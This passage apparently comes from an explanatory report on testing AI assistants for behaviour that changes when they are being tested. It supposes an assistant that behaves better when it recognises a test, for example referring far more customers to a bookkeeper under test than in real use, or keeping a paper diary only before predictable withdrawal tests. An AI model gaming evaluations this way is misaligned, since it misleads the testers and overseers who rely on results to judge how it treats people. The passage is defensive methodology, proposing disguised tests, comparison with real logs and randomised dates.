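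Testers can also wrongly pass an assistant that behaves well only when it is being tested. GPT-4o gave different results on the website and through the programmers' interface, which requires no deceit to explain, since the two versions had different instructions. But an assistant that could recognise a test might produce the same pattern by deliberately behaving better during it. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using the same product as customers and mixing their requests with ordinary ones. They can also compare the results with logs of real conversations. If an assistant refers 75 per cent of suitable questions to a bookkeeper in tests but 20 per cent in real use, the test result does not show how it treats customers.

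Withdrawal tests have a similar problem. If the assistant goes offline in the first week of every quarter, it could update the teacher's paper diary the week before and let it lapse the rest of the time. If testers chose the dates at random and kept them from the assistant, it would have to keep the diary accurate all year to pass.
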